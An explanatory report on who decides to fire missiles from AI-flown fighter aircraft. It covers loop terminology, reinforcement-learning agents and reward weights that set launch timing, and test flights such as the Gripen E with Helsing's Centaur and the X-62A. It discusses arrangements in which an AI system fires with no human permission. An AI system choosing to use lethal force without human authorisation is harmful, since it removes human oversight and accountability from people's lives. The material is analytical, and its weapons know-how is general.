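# Human control of missile launch in AI-flown fighter aircraft

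## What does it mean to have a human in, on or out of the loop?

An AI-flown fighter is a combat aircraft in which software, rather than a pilot, controls the manoeuvres. The software, called an AI agent, has usually learned its tactics by trial and error in simulation. Such agents have flown crewed fighters in the United States and Sweden, and uncrewed fighters have launched real missiles in tests. Air forces, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether an AI-flown fighter may ever fire without a person's permission. In this debate, they usually describe the person as being in, on or out of a "loop" of sensing, deciding and shooting.

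On 3 June 2025, an AI agent named Centaur, made by the German company Helsing, flew a Gripen E, a single-seat fighter built by the Swedish company Saab, against a crewed Gripen D over the Baltic Sea. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that Centaur used data from the aircraft's sensors to manoeuvre through a series of long-range engagements, and ended them by cueing the test pilot to fire. The missiles were simulated. Had they been real, one could have been launched because the pilot fired it, because the pilot agreed to the launch, because the pilot failed to object, or regardless of what the pilot did.

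Saab's position, for now, is that the pilot remains "the commander of the aircraft", as Johan Segertoft, who runs its Gripen business, told TWZ. The matter has become more pressing since then, because Saab says its own AI agents are ready for use. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reports that Saab has flown these agents on the Gripen E for about two years and told journalists in October 2026 that they were ready for operational deployment. The Swedish air force and its procurement agency still have to absorb them.

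A fighter pilot traditionally does three separate jobs alone: flying the aircraft, deciding to shoot, and carrying out the launch. Software can take over any one of them without taking over the others.

### The steps of a long-range engagement

Fights between modern fighters usually begin beyond visual range (BVR). *PoKER* (2026), a paper on predicting missile success, gives the typical distance as tens of kilometres. Scukins, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *BVR Gym*, a simulation environment from Saab and Sweden's Royal Institute of Technology, put the upper end at about 100 kilometres. Pilots can't see their opponents at these distances, so everything they know about them comes from instruments.

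First the radar detects something, and the aircraft's computer turns successive radar returns into a "track", a moving point with a position, speed and heading. Another aircraft may supply extra targeting data, as an airborne radar aircraft did for both Gripens in the Baltic flights. The next step is identification, the judgement that the track is hostile and not an airliner or a friendly aircraft. The pilot then manoeuvres for a good shot. Unlike in a dogfight, pilots at these distances avoid violent turns because an aircraft loses speed and height when it turns. In *BVR Gym*, the agent therefore sets only a heading, an altitude and a throttle position, and an autopilot does the rest.

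The manoeuvring is meant to bring the aircraft into the launch envelope, the set of ranges, speeds and angles from which its missile can reach the target. *PoKER* defines a maximum range against a target that does not react to the missile, and the chance of a hit drops if the target turns and runs. The target can no longer escape by running once it is inside a closer "no escape zone". Being within range therefore does not settle whether to shoot. According to Scukins and colleagues, firing too soon may give away the aircraft's position, while waiting too long lets the opponent shoot first. Pilots commonly rely on experience alone to decide when to engage a particular aircraft, according to *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (2021), which proposes software to help with that decision.

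After the pilot launches, the missile still needs guiding, and the aircraft has to break off before an enemy missile arrives. Such missiles can fly for up to several minutes, and operators tend to lose track of some incoming threats, according to *Deep Learning Based Situation Awareness for Multiple Missiles Evasion* (2024). An incoming missile is usually too small for radar to follow at long range, and the pilot may have seen only the flash of its launch.

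Ordinary fighters already automate much of an engagement. Their systems detect and track targets, estimate whether a missile can reach them, and do nearly all the guiding after launch. The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* gives a longer list of functions already automated in weapons generally: identifying, tracking and prioritising targets, cueing them to operators, timing the shot, homing in and timing the detonation. In a conventional cockpit the pilot still manoeuvres the aircraft, has the final word on who is hostile, and decides whether to shoot. An agent like Centaur takes over the manoeuvring and a share of the judgement about timing. This leaves the human little more than the final word on who is hostile and the decision to shoot, which are the parts people argue about.

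### The missile after launch

One kind of autonomy in this sequence is old, and few people object to it. The AIM-120 AMRAAM, the standard American radar-guided missile, finishes its attack without the pilot. Before launch, the aircraft's fire-control system programs the missile's autopilot to reach a "homing basket" near the target, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. On a long shot, the missile flies there by inertial guidance, working out its position from its own motion, while the launching aircraft sends corrections by data link. Once the target is close enough, the missile switches on its own radar and steers itself to the target, where a proximity fuse sets off the warhead. The pilot can meanwhile turn away or fire at another target. The U.S. Air Force's *AIM-120 AMRAAM* (2022) calls this "launch and leave". The missile entered Air Force service in 1991,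 and 42 countries have bought it, according to *AMRAAM*, a fact sheet from NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command.

According to *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, whether a human is in the loop of an AMRAAM missile shot depends on where one draws the loop. A human is in the loop if it covers the pilot's decision to launch, but not if it covers only the missile's last seconds.

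That is true, but the two loops are not equally important. A person picked the aircraft that the missile is chasing, and the seeker only has to find that aircraft again. This works only if the seeker is pointed at the right aircraft when it activates. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) makes this condition explicit, counting such missiles as semi-autonomous where crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view at activation. A missile that chases a target the pilot chose is therefore a poor precedent for an aircraft that chooses targets itself. It does show that people have long accepted launches they cannot supervise to the end, provided a person chose the target at the start.

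### If the person does nothing

With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until a person approves that engagement, so no missile is launched if the person does nothing. With a human on the loop, the system can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the launch goes ahead unless the person intervenes. With a human out of the loop, the system can fire by itself and no person can intervene in time.

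Air defence systems differ in what happens when the operator does not or cannot act. The Patriot missile system can select targets by itself but will not engage until a human presses a "Confirm" button, according to The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons*. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships, fires unless somebody aborts, as The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* points out. The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that, like Phalanx, have human-supervised autonomous modes for attacks that come too fast for a human response.

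The border between "on" and "out" is much less firm than the border between "in" and "on". A person with a stop button is on the loop if they have half a minute to use it, but in practice out of the loop if they have only half a second. Human Rights Watch took this view in 2015, when it defined fully autonomous weapons to include those with such limited human supervision that people are effectively out of the loop. The Future of Life Institute cites this definition.

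The test of doing nothing gives different answers for different jobs, which matters more for fighters than for ship guns. In the Gripen, if the pilot did nothing while Centaur flew, the aircraft kept manoeuvring, so the pilot was on the loop for flying. If the pilot did nothing after the cue to fire, no missile left the aircraft, so the same pilot was in the loop for weapons. A reader who sees "human on the loop" in a press release therefore has to find out which job it refers to.

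A human "on the loop" is often supervising the aircraft's flying. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, uses "human-on-the-loop" for tests in which an agent flies a modified F-16 while a pilot in the cockpit monitors it and can take back control by flipping a switch. This use of the term does not cover weapons. When the defence company Anduril first flew its uncrewed fighter, the YFQ-44A, in 2025, its vice president likewise described an operator "on the loop" of an aircraft that follows a mission plan and lands at the push of a button. SETA's *Next in Aerial Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary on that flight, takes the phrase as reassurance that a human can override mistaken targeting. That may be true, but the vice president's remark is weak evidence for it because it concerned navigation and landing.

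The US Air Force used different words for the other aircraft in the same programme, the YFQ-42A, which fired its first AMRAAM in November 2026. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) quotes a release in which the service explained that it had used earlier flights with inert weapons to check that the aircraft executed "operator commands" precisely. This sounds like a person in the loop for the weapon, though the wording doesn't identify who decided to shoot.

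Definitions written for a general audience can also confuse flying the aircraft with firing its weapons. Arun Dawson, a researcher at King's College London whose article TechCentral republished in 2025, illustrates "in the loop" with remotely piloted aircraft, where an operator stays in control, and "out of the loop" with AI that selects and engages targets. The first example is largely about flying, while the second is about the use of weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) takes the safer approach of applying all three terms only to weapons, matching them to the US legal categories. This report does the same from here on unless it says otherwise.

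### Four arrangements for the shot

The loop terms also leave out when the person decides. The Conversation's article distinguishes a "firing loop", in which a human takes part in each shot, from a "policy loop", in which humans write the rules that the weapon then follows mechanically. Someone who draws a box on a map before take-off and permits attacks on a certain type of aircraft inside it is giving advance authorisation. This is a real decision, but it is made before anybody knows which aircraft will turn up.

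With timing added, there are four ways to arrange the shot in an AI-flown fighter.

| Arrangement | Who decides to shoot | Who or what carries out the launch | If the person does nothing | Human's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI advises and the pilot fires | The pilot | The pilot | No shot | In the loop |
| The AI asks and a person approves | The person who approves | The system | No shot | In the loop |
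| The AI fires within limits set in advance | A person sets the limits; the system picks the target and the moment | The system | A shot, if the limits allow it | On the loop if someone can stop it in time, otherwise out |
| The AI fires with no human permission | The system | The system | A shot | Out of the loop |

The first two arrangements look nearly identical from outside, and both count as "in the loop", but they require different things of the person. A pilot who receives a cue still has to fire the missile, while a person who receives a request only has to approve it, and could do so from another cockpit or from the ground. Published accounts of the Baltic flights don't make this distinction clear. Saab (2025) announced that Centaur "cued the pilot to fire", while Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* describes the agent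 as issuing "fire commands". The difference in wording had no practical consequence because the missiles were simulated. With real missiles, it would matter whether the agent gave the pilot a cue that could be ignored or gave the aircraft a command that it would obey.

The third arrangement covers the widest range of cases. It includes Phalanx, whose crew switches it on for a known kind of threat, and the Swedish drone described in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), which relied on a map drawn by a human. How much a human decides in these cases depends almost entirely on the limits. Permission to attack "these two bombers, in this corridor, for the next ten minutes" comes close to approving a single shot. If the limits are "anything hostile, anywhere in the theatre, until further notice", the human's permission is only nominal, and the aircraft would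 behave much like one in the fourth row.

Even the fourth arrangement involves people. The political scientist Heather Roff, in the Future of Life Institute's *Problem defining autonomous weapons*, dismisses the idea of an aircraft that spontaneously goes to war, since humans will always decide to use these systems. She therefore objects to loop language, because one can always find a human in some loop, and finding one lets people push the difficulties with autonomy aside. In the fourth arrangement, a person sends the aircraft up, but nobody permits it to fire, either at the particular target or at targets of that class.

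Some writers, including DiNapoli (2026) in *The End of the Loop*, are dissatisfied with the loop terms and prefer the standard of meaningful human control, a phrase coined by the campaign group Article 36. Under this standard, people must have real, informed and accountable control over each use of force rather than a nominal role. Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that supporters have not settled what the standard requires in practice. It is therefore unclear whether a pilot who presses the button when prompted would meet it.

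## How does an AI fly a fighter to a firing position?

By the time an agent cues the pilot to fire, it has made a long series of choices that determine the height, speed, angle and distance at which the missile will launch, and how exposed the aircraft is while the pilot thinks. The decision left to the pilot therefore depends partly on how the agent learned to make those choices.

Published research usually uses reinforcement learning. The software tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that have earned the most, without being given the correct move for each situation. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) describe the resulting trade-off in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. An agent that only repeats what has worked collects a steady reward, but it must sometimes try other actions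 to find better ones.

### Observations, actions and rewards

*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents an open simulator that gives its agent a table with one row for each aircraft and missile in the fight. Each row holds 40 numbers for things such as position, speed, orientation, side and weapon state. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, give their agent only the distance between each pair of aircraft, the difference in their speeds, and a measure of which one points more directly at the other. They deliberately leave out the location of the fight so that tactics learned in one place carry over to another.

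An agent in a real fighter needs more than geometric data. *AI on wings*, a 2025 set of slides by Nilsson, Saab's head of Advanced Programs, lists the inputs of Centaur, the Helsing agent that flew the Gripen E. They include the aircraft's own radar data, a combined picture from sources such as a radar aircraft, tasks from commanders, the mission plan, and the rules of engagement (the orders on when force is allowed).

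Every 0.4 seconds, the agent in BVR Sim chooses one of 15 heading changes, one of 15 altitude changes, one of 9 speed changes, and whether to fire. As in *BVR Gym*, a conventional flight controller moves the control surfaces and throttle to make these changes, so the agent can learn tactics without first learning to keep the aircraft upright.

The reward is a weighted sum. Sun and Tan write it as

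r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

where each r measures one thing that the designer cares about and each w sets how much it counts. Their list includes closing on the opponent, keeping a height advantage, a missile's result, evading incoming missiles, surviving, and winning. It also includes a penalty for launching a second missile needlessly. The designer can switch off any term by giving it a weight of zero. The list has no term for shooting at the wrong aircraft. An agent trained this way learns when a shot is likely to pay off, and learns nothing about whether the target is hostile.

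Rewarding only victory rarely works, because an untrained agent may never win by chance and so have no wins to learn from. Pope and colleagues had this problem in dogfighting, where success required a narrow pointing angle at close range. They used "reward shaping", which gives the agent extra reward for intermediate steps that experts consider useful. This speeds up learning, but it also builds the designers' opinions about good tactics into the agent.

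Those opinions can be wrong in ways that appear only in training. Dantas and colleagues first tried rewarding each aircraft in a pair for its own advantage, such as getting closer to an opponent. The two aircraft then pursued conflicting goals and left their formation uncovered. When the researchers instead based the reward on the whole team's summed angular advantage, the aircraft began to support each other without being told to. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison rests on informal tests.

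Opponents matter as much as rewards, since an agent learns to beat whatever it meets. BVR Sim offers scripted opponents that fly straight, move at random, attack aggressively, keep their distance, or accept mutual destruction. An agent trained against a script may learn only how to beat that script. Dantas and colleagues name this as a risk for their own agents, whose opponents never adapted. The standard remedy is self-play, in which an agent fights copies of itself and so faces an opponent that improves at the same rate. However, the copies can become expert at beating each other with tactics that no real enemy would use. Both papers leave self-play for later work.

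### The launch envelope and the moment to fire

A missile's launch envelope changes shape constantly. The rocket motor burns for only part of the flight, and then the missile coasts, losing speed to drag and turning. In the equation that Sun and Tan use, drag grows with the density of the air and with the square of the missile's speed. A missile therefore reaches farther when launched high up, in thin air, than when launched low down. A fast launching aircraft gives the missile more initial speed, and a target flying towards it reduces the distance it has to cover.

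A missile's speed on arrival matters as much as whether it arrives. Sun and Tan simulated an AIM-120 fired at an F-16 flying straight, about 30 kilometres away. The missile took 36 seconds and arrived at Mach 1.35 with simple guidance, compared with 28 seconds and Mach 1.71 when the guidance first made it climb into thinner air. They present this single case only as a check that the model gives sensible results. Speed on arrival matters because the target's last turns are the most likely to make the missile miss. *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (2025) reports that evasive manoeuvres barely disturb a missile at long distance but affect it strongly once it is close.

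An agent can improve its shot by flying higher, faster or closer. Each change also affects the opponent's chances, because the opponent has an envelope too. The agent has to choose its position and timing together, because whether it should turn towards the enemy immediately depends on when it will shoot, and the best time to shoot depends on where the turn takes it.

This makes it awkward to have a machine fly the aircraft and a human fire the missile. The agent's manoeuvres make sense only if the shot comes at about the time its training assumed. If the pilot takes another 15 seconds to think, the aircraft may be left in a position that was chosen for the shot and is poor for anything else. Designers could train the agent to expect a delay, but they would have to decide how long it should be.

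### How the reward sets the moment to fire

Suppose an agent can fire now or wait. If it fires now, it hits with probability 0.5 and runs a 0.2 risk of losing its own aircraft. If it waits, it gets closer: the chance of a hit rises to 0.7, but the risk of loss rises to 0.5. Let a hit be worth 1, and let w be the weight the designer puts on losing the aircraft. Then

score = probability of a hit − w × probability of loss.

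| Weight on own loss | Fire now | Wait | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | Fire now |
| 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45 | Wait |

Both rows use the same missile, enemy and odds, but the designer's choice of weight changes which option scores higher. The change happens at a weight of two-thirds, where both options score about 0.37. If the agent can also break off, with no hit, no risk and a score of 0, it turns away without firing when the weight is above 2.5.

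Real training setups contain such weights, even when nobody presents them as judgements about risk. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026), two aircraft fight two others, and when time runs out the side with more survivors wins. Losing one aircraft to destroy one enemy leaves the sides level, which amounts to a weight of 1. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026) penalises the agent for losing its aircraft and for each missile it uses. In the toy example, a penalty per missile would lower the scores for firing now and for waiting by the same amount, so the agent's preference between them would not change. Breaking off would compare better with both.

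A designer might well give danger to the aircraft a low weight if it is uncrewed, since losing it kills nobody on board. In a crewed fighter, the same agent would hold the shot until the position was more dangerous than the pilot would have accepted. The pilot gets a cue but can't see the weight that influenced its timing. The pilot can refuse a cue that comes too early, but if it comes too late, the better shot has already gone. Whoever set the weights, months before the flight, therefore made part of the decision to shoot.

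The trade-off in the toy example also exists in practice, but it is harder to inspect. A real agent does not look up two probabilities and compare them, and a reward with a dozen terms has no single break-even point that an engineer could read off.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, the best-known early demonstration, left out the decision to shoot. DARPA had eight teams enter software agents in simulated one-against-one dogfights between F-16s. The trials were a low-risk first step in Air Combat Evolution, the programme that later put agents into a real aircraft. The entries ranged from hand-written rules to systems that learned everything from scratch. They practised against agents that DARPA supplied, against each other and against human fighter pilots.

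Pope and colleagues, then mostly at Lockheed Martin, came second. Their agent's lower layer had three separately trained policies, each good at a particular part of a dogfight, and its upper layer was another policy that chose which of the three should fly. The lower layer moved the control surfaces and throttle 50 times per simulated second. The agent beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course by five fights to none.

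The conditions favoured software. The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and damage, which no real pilot has. There were no missiles and no trigger. An agent did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away (roughly 150 to 900 metres) and inside a two-degree cone in front of its nose. Damage built up faster at closer range. An agent lost if it took too much damage or dropped below 1,000 feet, and the fight was a draw if neither had lost after 300 seconds.

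The 5–0 score is good evidence that an agent with perfect information can point an aircraft better than an expert can. It doesn't show how well the agent would decide whether to shoot, because the simulator counted hits for as long as the aircraft was correctly aligned, with no separate decision to fire.

### Who fires in the long-range studies

Recent research has moved to fights beyond visual range, where launching a missile is a separate act that not all designers have assigned to the agent.

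Dantas and colleagues simulated two F-16s against two others, with six missiles each. The sides faced each other head-on at 25,000 feet, between 37 and 111 kilometres apart. The researchers replaced only the part of an existing rule-based pilot that manoeuvres during an engagement with a learned one. The old rules still handled collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base. The learned part chose a heading and a speed and held them for about five seconds. It could not launch a missile, so something outside it did, but the paper does not specify what.

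The paper compared four training algorithms, running each five times for 500,000 steps. The most successful was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that improves an agent in small, cautious steps. Training with PPO took between six and seven hours. Pilots from the Brazilian Air Force watched recordings of the PPO agents and recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training. This is encouraging, but it is an opinion about recordings, and the paper gives reward curves instead of win rates. The aircraft also never changed altitude, so the agents could not use one of the main ways of improving a missile shot.

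In BVR Sim the agent does decide when to fire. The simulator then picks a missile and an eligible target that the radar is tracking. Sun and Tan's agents fought one-on-one against a fixed, rule-based opponent, with 960 fights for each type of aircraft. An agent trained only on the F-16 won 53% of its fights in that aircraft. Training on five types raised this to 66%, while a rule-based baseline won 32%. Averaged over all five types, the agent with the broader training won 55% and the baseline 20%. Agents trained by trial and error can therefore beat simple rules at a task that includes timing the shot. The results don't show how an agent would do against an opponent that learns, and Sun and Tan had only totals from older runs to work with.

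| Simulation | What the agent commands | What fires the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight | Control surfaces and throttle | Nothing; pointing the nose does damage |
| BVR Gym | Heading, altitude and throttle | The simulator, automatically |
| Dantas and colleagues | Heading and speed | Something outside the learned policy |
| Sun and Tan | Heading, altitude, speed and the decision to fire | The agent; the simulator picks target and missile |

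None of these simulations includes a person who might refuse a launch. A researcher could add one but would have to retrain the agent, because a human who sometimes refuses or hesitates changes which positions are worth reaching. A high win rate in a simulator where the agent or an automatic rule fires is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent would work with a pilot who decides whether to fire.

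Nilsson lists target engagement among Centaur's outputs, alongside navigation and manoeuvring, but does not specify whether the aircraft treats the engagement output as a cue or as a command.

### From simulation to flight

Researchers train agents in simulators because real flights are expensive and a learning agent crashes a lot. The agent learns the simulator's mistakes along with its physics, so its judgment of a good shot is only as good as the missile model it trained on. BVR Sim uses simplified public figures for radars and missiles, and its treatment of weather, terrain, communications and electronic warfare is incomplete. More accurate figures exist, but *PoKER*, which predicts the chance that a missile will hit, relies on classified data that outsiders cannot check.

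A small mismatch in how an aircraft responds to commands can badly hurt an agent's performance. In one of Sun and Tan's experiments, the agent that had trained only on the F-16 flew a simulated F-22. It won 80% of its fights with a flight controller tuned to the F-22 and none with the F-16's controller. The tactics were the same in both cases, but with the F-16's controller, the F-22 responded differently from the aircraft the agent had trained on. A real aircraft differs from its simulated version in less obvious ways, and the engineers do not know all of them in advance.

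Sensors are a harder problem because a radar track is an estimate, which may be late or wrong, or may belong to a different aircraft. An incoming missile can also give no warning until it is close, according to *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile*.

Dantas and colleagues studied missing information in a different kind of learning, in which software imitates a human. They recorded one pilot flying the same diving attack on a ground target 30 times in a simulator, and trained networks to predict the pilot's control movements. With full information, a network that used only data from the present instant explained 73% of the variation in the pilot's commands. This fell to 32% when the researchers withheld speeds, accelerations and similar quantities. The figure for a network with a short memory fell less, from 97% to 67%, presumably because it could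 work out speed from successive positions. The experiment removed information but did not falsify any, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a radar track that looks good but is wrong.

Such errors matter more for firing than for flying, because an agent cannot take back a launch. If it turns the wrong way because of a bad track, it can correct the turn at the next step, which comes less than a second later in BVR Sim. Evidence that an agent flies safely on imperfect data is therefore not enough to trust it to launch a missile.

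The move from simulator to aircraft can still be quick. Saab and Helsing began their project on 1 January 2025, and Centaur first flew on 28 May. Nilsson describes a weekly cycle in which Helsing trained a new version for three or four days, running many copies at once to collect about 30 years of simulated flying, and Saab then tested it. Saab's own agents flew millions of simulated hours in training, according to Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*. The duels took place inside a fixed area. Nilsson's slides list the score in May as "50/50", with no explanation of what he counted.

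American tests have meanwhile gone from one uncrewed aircraft to two. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed fighters meant to fly alongside crewed ones. In February 2026, Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) announced that the company's software had flown a single prototype over the Mojave Desert. On 26 October 2026, the same software flew two FQ-44As at the Nevada Test and Training Range. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026), in a Greek aviation magazine, reported that they kept formation and carried out coordinated combat manoeuvres beyond visual range. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes this as the first time that CCAs had flown this way.

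Comoglio (2026), in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*, attributes the account to Shield AI, which sells the software. He adds that an F-22 pilot had directed an FQ-44A a few weeks earlier. In the October test, a ground operator gave the pair general instructions and did not need to guide them continuously, according to an AI-generated summary accompanying the Greek article. The magazine warns that such summaries can contain mistakes.

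The October flight is evidence about the first of the pilot's three jobs, flying the aircraft. It shows that software can coordinate two real fighters, which Dantas and colleagues had done only in a two-dimensional simulation. It does not show whether the pair could have found good shots against an enemy trying to do the same, or who would have approved them. If such pairs work in combat, both aircraft could reach firing positions at nearly the same moment, and a single operator would have to judge two shots at once.

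## What have pilots done in the fighters that AI has flown?

When an AI agent flies a crewed fighter, the person who would decide whether to fire is on board. Since December 2022, agents have flown the X-62A, a one-off American F-16 rebuilt for experiments, as well as the Gripen E and several F-16s fitted with an autonomy kit. The people aboard have mostly switched the agent on, checked that it flew safely, and stayed ready to switch it off. The 2025 Gripen flights are the only ones in which a pilot has been publicly described as having a part in firing, and those missiles were simulated.

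| Test | People aboard | Opponent | Weapons | Who decided to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Safety pilot | Simulated aircraft | Simulated | Not disclosed |
| X-62A, September 2023 | Two pilots | Crewed F-16 | No live weapons reported | Not disclosed |
| X-62A, May 2024 | Air Force Secretary and safety pilot | Crewed F-16 | No live weapons reported | Not disclosed |
| Gripen E with Centaur, May and June 2025 | One pilot | Crewed Gripen D | Simulated | The pilot, on the agent's cue |
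| X-62A, April 2026 | Not disclosed | T-38 jet trainer | None reported | No shot reported |
| F-16 with autonomy kit, July 2026 | Pilot | Not disclosed | None reported | No shot reported |
| Gripen E with Saab's own agents, about 2024 to 2026 | One pilot | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

### The X-62A and its safety pilots

The X-62A, also called VISTA, has two seats and can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The US Air Force has used it for test flying for more than three decades, and an upgrade later allowed AI agents to fly it. In early December 2022, the companies EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, took turns testing their agents on it. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the agents faced simulated adversaries and had simulated weapons. A safety pilot was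 aboard to take control back from the AI if anything went wrong. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme for DARPA, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulator.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew two weeks of practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first such tests in the air. The agent began with defensive flying and moved on to attacks, including head-on passes. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which is probably their closing speed rather than the speed of either aircraft.

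Agents in the simulator had beaten human pilots without having to follow the same rules. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), those agents had not yet learned the training rules for mock combat, the weapons engagement zones that limit where a weapon may engage, or safety guidelines, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Engineers added the structural limits before the live dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. As a reason for caution, Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, pointed to dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades, all with humans flying.

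Two pilots sat in the X-62A during these tests, monitoring its systems and switching between AI agents to compare them. Either pilot could disengage the AI independently of the software. Kohler reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is a good result for software that was learning to fly close to another aircraft, but there were only 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and the testers chose the conditions.

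Besides its pilots, the X-62A has an automatic cut-out called the "safety trip" system, which the Air Force Research Laboratory credits with letting engineers change an agent and fly it again within hours. Test teams can risk trying unproven software when both a machine and a person are ready to cut it off. The claim that the pilots never took over is therefore weaker than it first appears, because it does not cover how often the automatic system stepped in.

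The agent also had help finding its opponent. Hefron told reporters that ACE had always planned to pass each aircraft's position and movement to the other by data link, according to The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*. Engineers put pods on both aircraft for this purpose. A human pilot in a dogfight has to keep looking for the enemy and can lose sight of it. In war, an enemy would not transmit its position.

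Nobody fires a live missile or gun at a crewed aircraft in training, so any shots in the dogfights were simulated. The Air Force and DARPA have not explained how they scored such shots, or whether the agent, a pilot or an automatic rule would have triggered them. Hefron and Valpiani also declined to tell reporters how often the AI won, and Hefron cited classification. The dogfights are therefore evidence that an agent can fly a real fighter close to another one without colliding with it, but they provide almost no evidence about who would decide to shoot.

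Pilots were eventually supposed to concentrate on the wider battle while the AI fought at close range. A related part of ACE studied whether they would trust the AI enough to do this. Test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their bodily responses. DARPA described the method in 2023 and planned further trust tests in the X-62A, but it gave no results. Such results would bear more directly on the pilot's future role than the dogfights do, since a pilot who doesn't trust the agent will keep watching it and get little else done.

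### Frank Kendall's ride

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force (the service's top civilian official), has come closest so far to being a passenger in an AI-flown fighter. He told senators in April 2024 that a pilot would come along who "will just be watching, as I will be". On the flight that May, he sat in the front seat of the X-62A and the safety pilot sat behind him.

*An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) describes a flight that Copp watched for the Associated Press. The AI-controlled jet flew against an F-16 with a human pilot for about an hour. It exceeded 550 miles per hour, pulled up to five times the force of gravity, and came within 1,000 feet of the other jet as each tried to force the other into a vulnerable position.

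The Air Force published two differing accounts of how long the people aboard left the controls alone. The U.S. Air Force's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* says that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls "throughout several test runs" against the other aircraft. The Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* says that neither touched them during the entire test flight. The first account is safer to rely on because it leaves open who took off, landed and flew between the runs.

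In either version, Kendall had nothing to do, which was acceptable because a safety pilot could take over. According to FlightGlobal, one is always aboard when the X-62A flies. The flight therefore did not test whether a fighter can safely carry only a passenger.

Copp reports that after landing, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the AI, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons in war. That went beyond what the AI had done on the flight. Kendall also said that there would always be human oversight when weapons are used. The two remarks are compatible if a person sets limits in advance and the AI chooses when to launch within them, though Kendall did not describe such an arrangement in Copp's report.

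The remark matters because it shows what the head of the service was willing to consider, but it rests on the wrong kind of evidence for a judgement about the technology. Kendall had watched an agent manoeuvre against a single aircraft that everyone involved had already identified, with no live missile and no bystanders. AI had flown only about two dozen dogfights by then, the first in September 2023. Copp adds that some of the agents were already beating human pilots, but an agent that can win a dogfight may still be unable to tell when not to shoot.

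### Real sensors and enforced limits

Later X-62A tests dealt with some of the weaknesses of the dogfights. As recently as May 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, a paper introducing a simulator for air combat agents, objected that the aircraft's AI tests did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

The Air Force addressed the first of these objections in April 2026. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) describes eight flights in which an AI agent made 27 intercepts of a T-38, a jet trainer that served as the target. The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that tracked the T-38 by its heat and passed the data to the agent, which steered the X-62A into position. Earlier tests had relied more heavily on simulated target information.

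This is progress on the first of the pilot's jobs, flying the aircraft. It also matters for missile launch, because a launch decision can only be as good as the track it relies on, and here an agent followed a track from a working sensor. However, everyone knew in advance that the warm object in front of the X-62A was the T-38, so the agent did not have to tell an enemy from an airliner. Ryan mentions no weapons, real or simulated.

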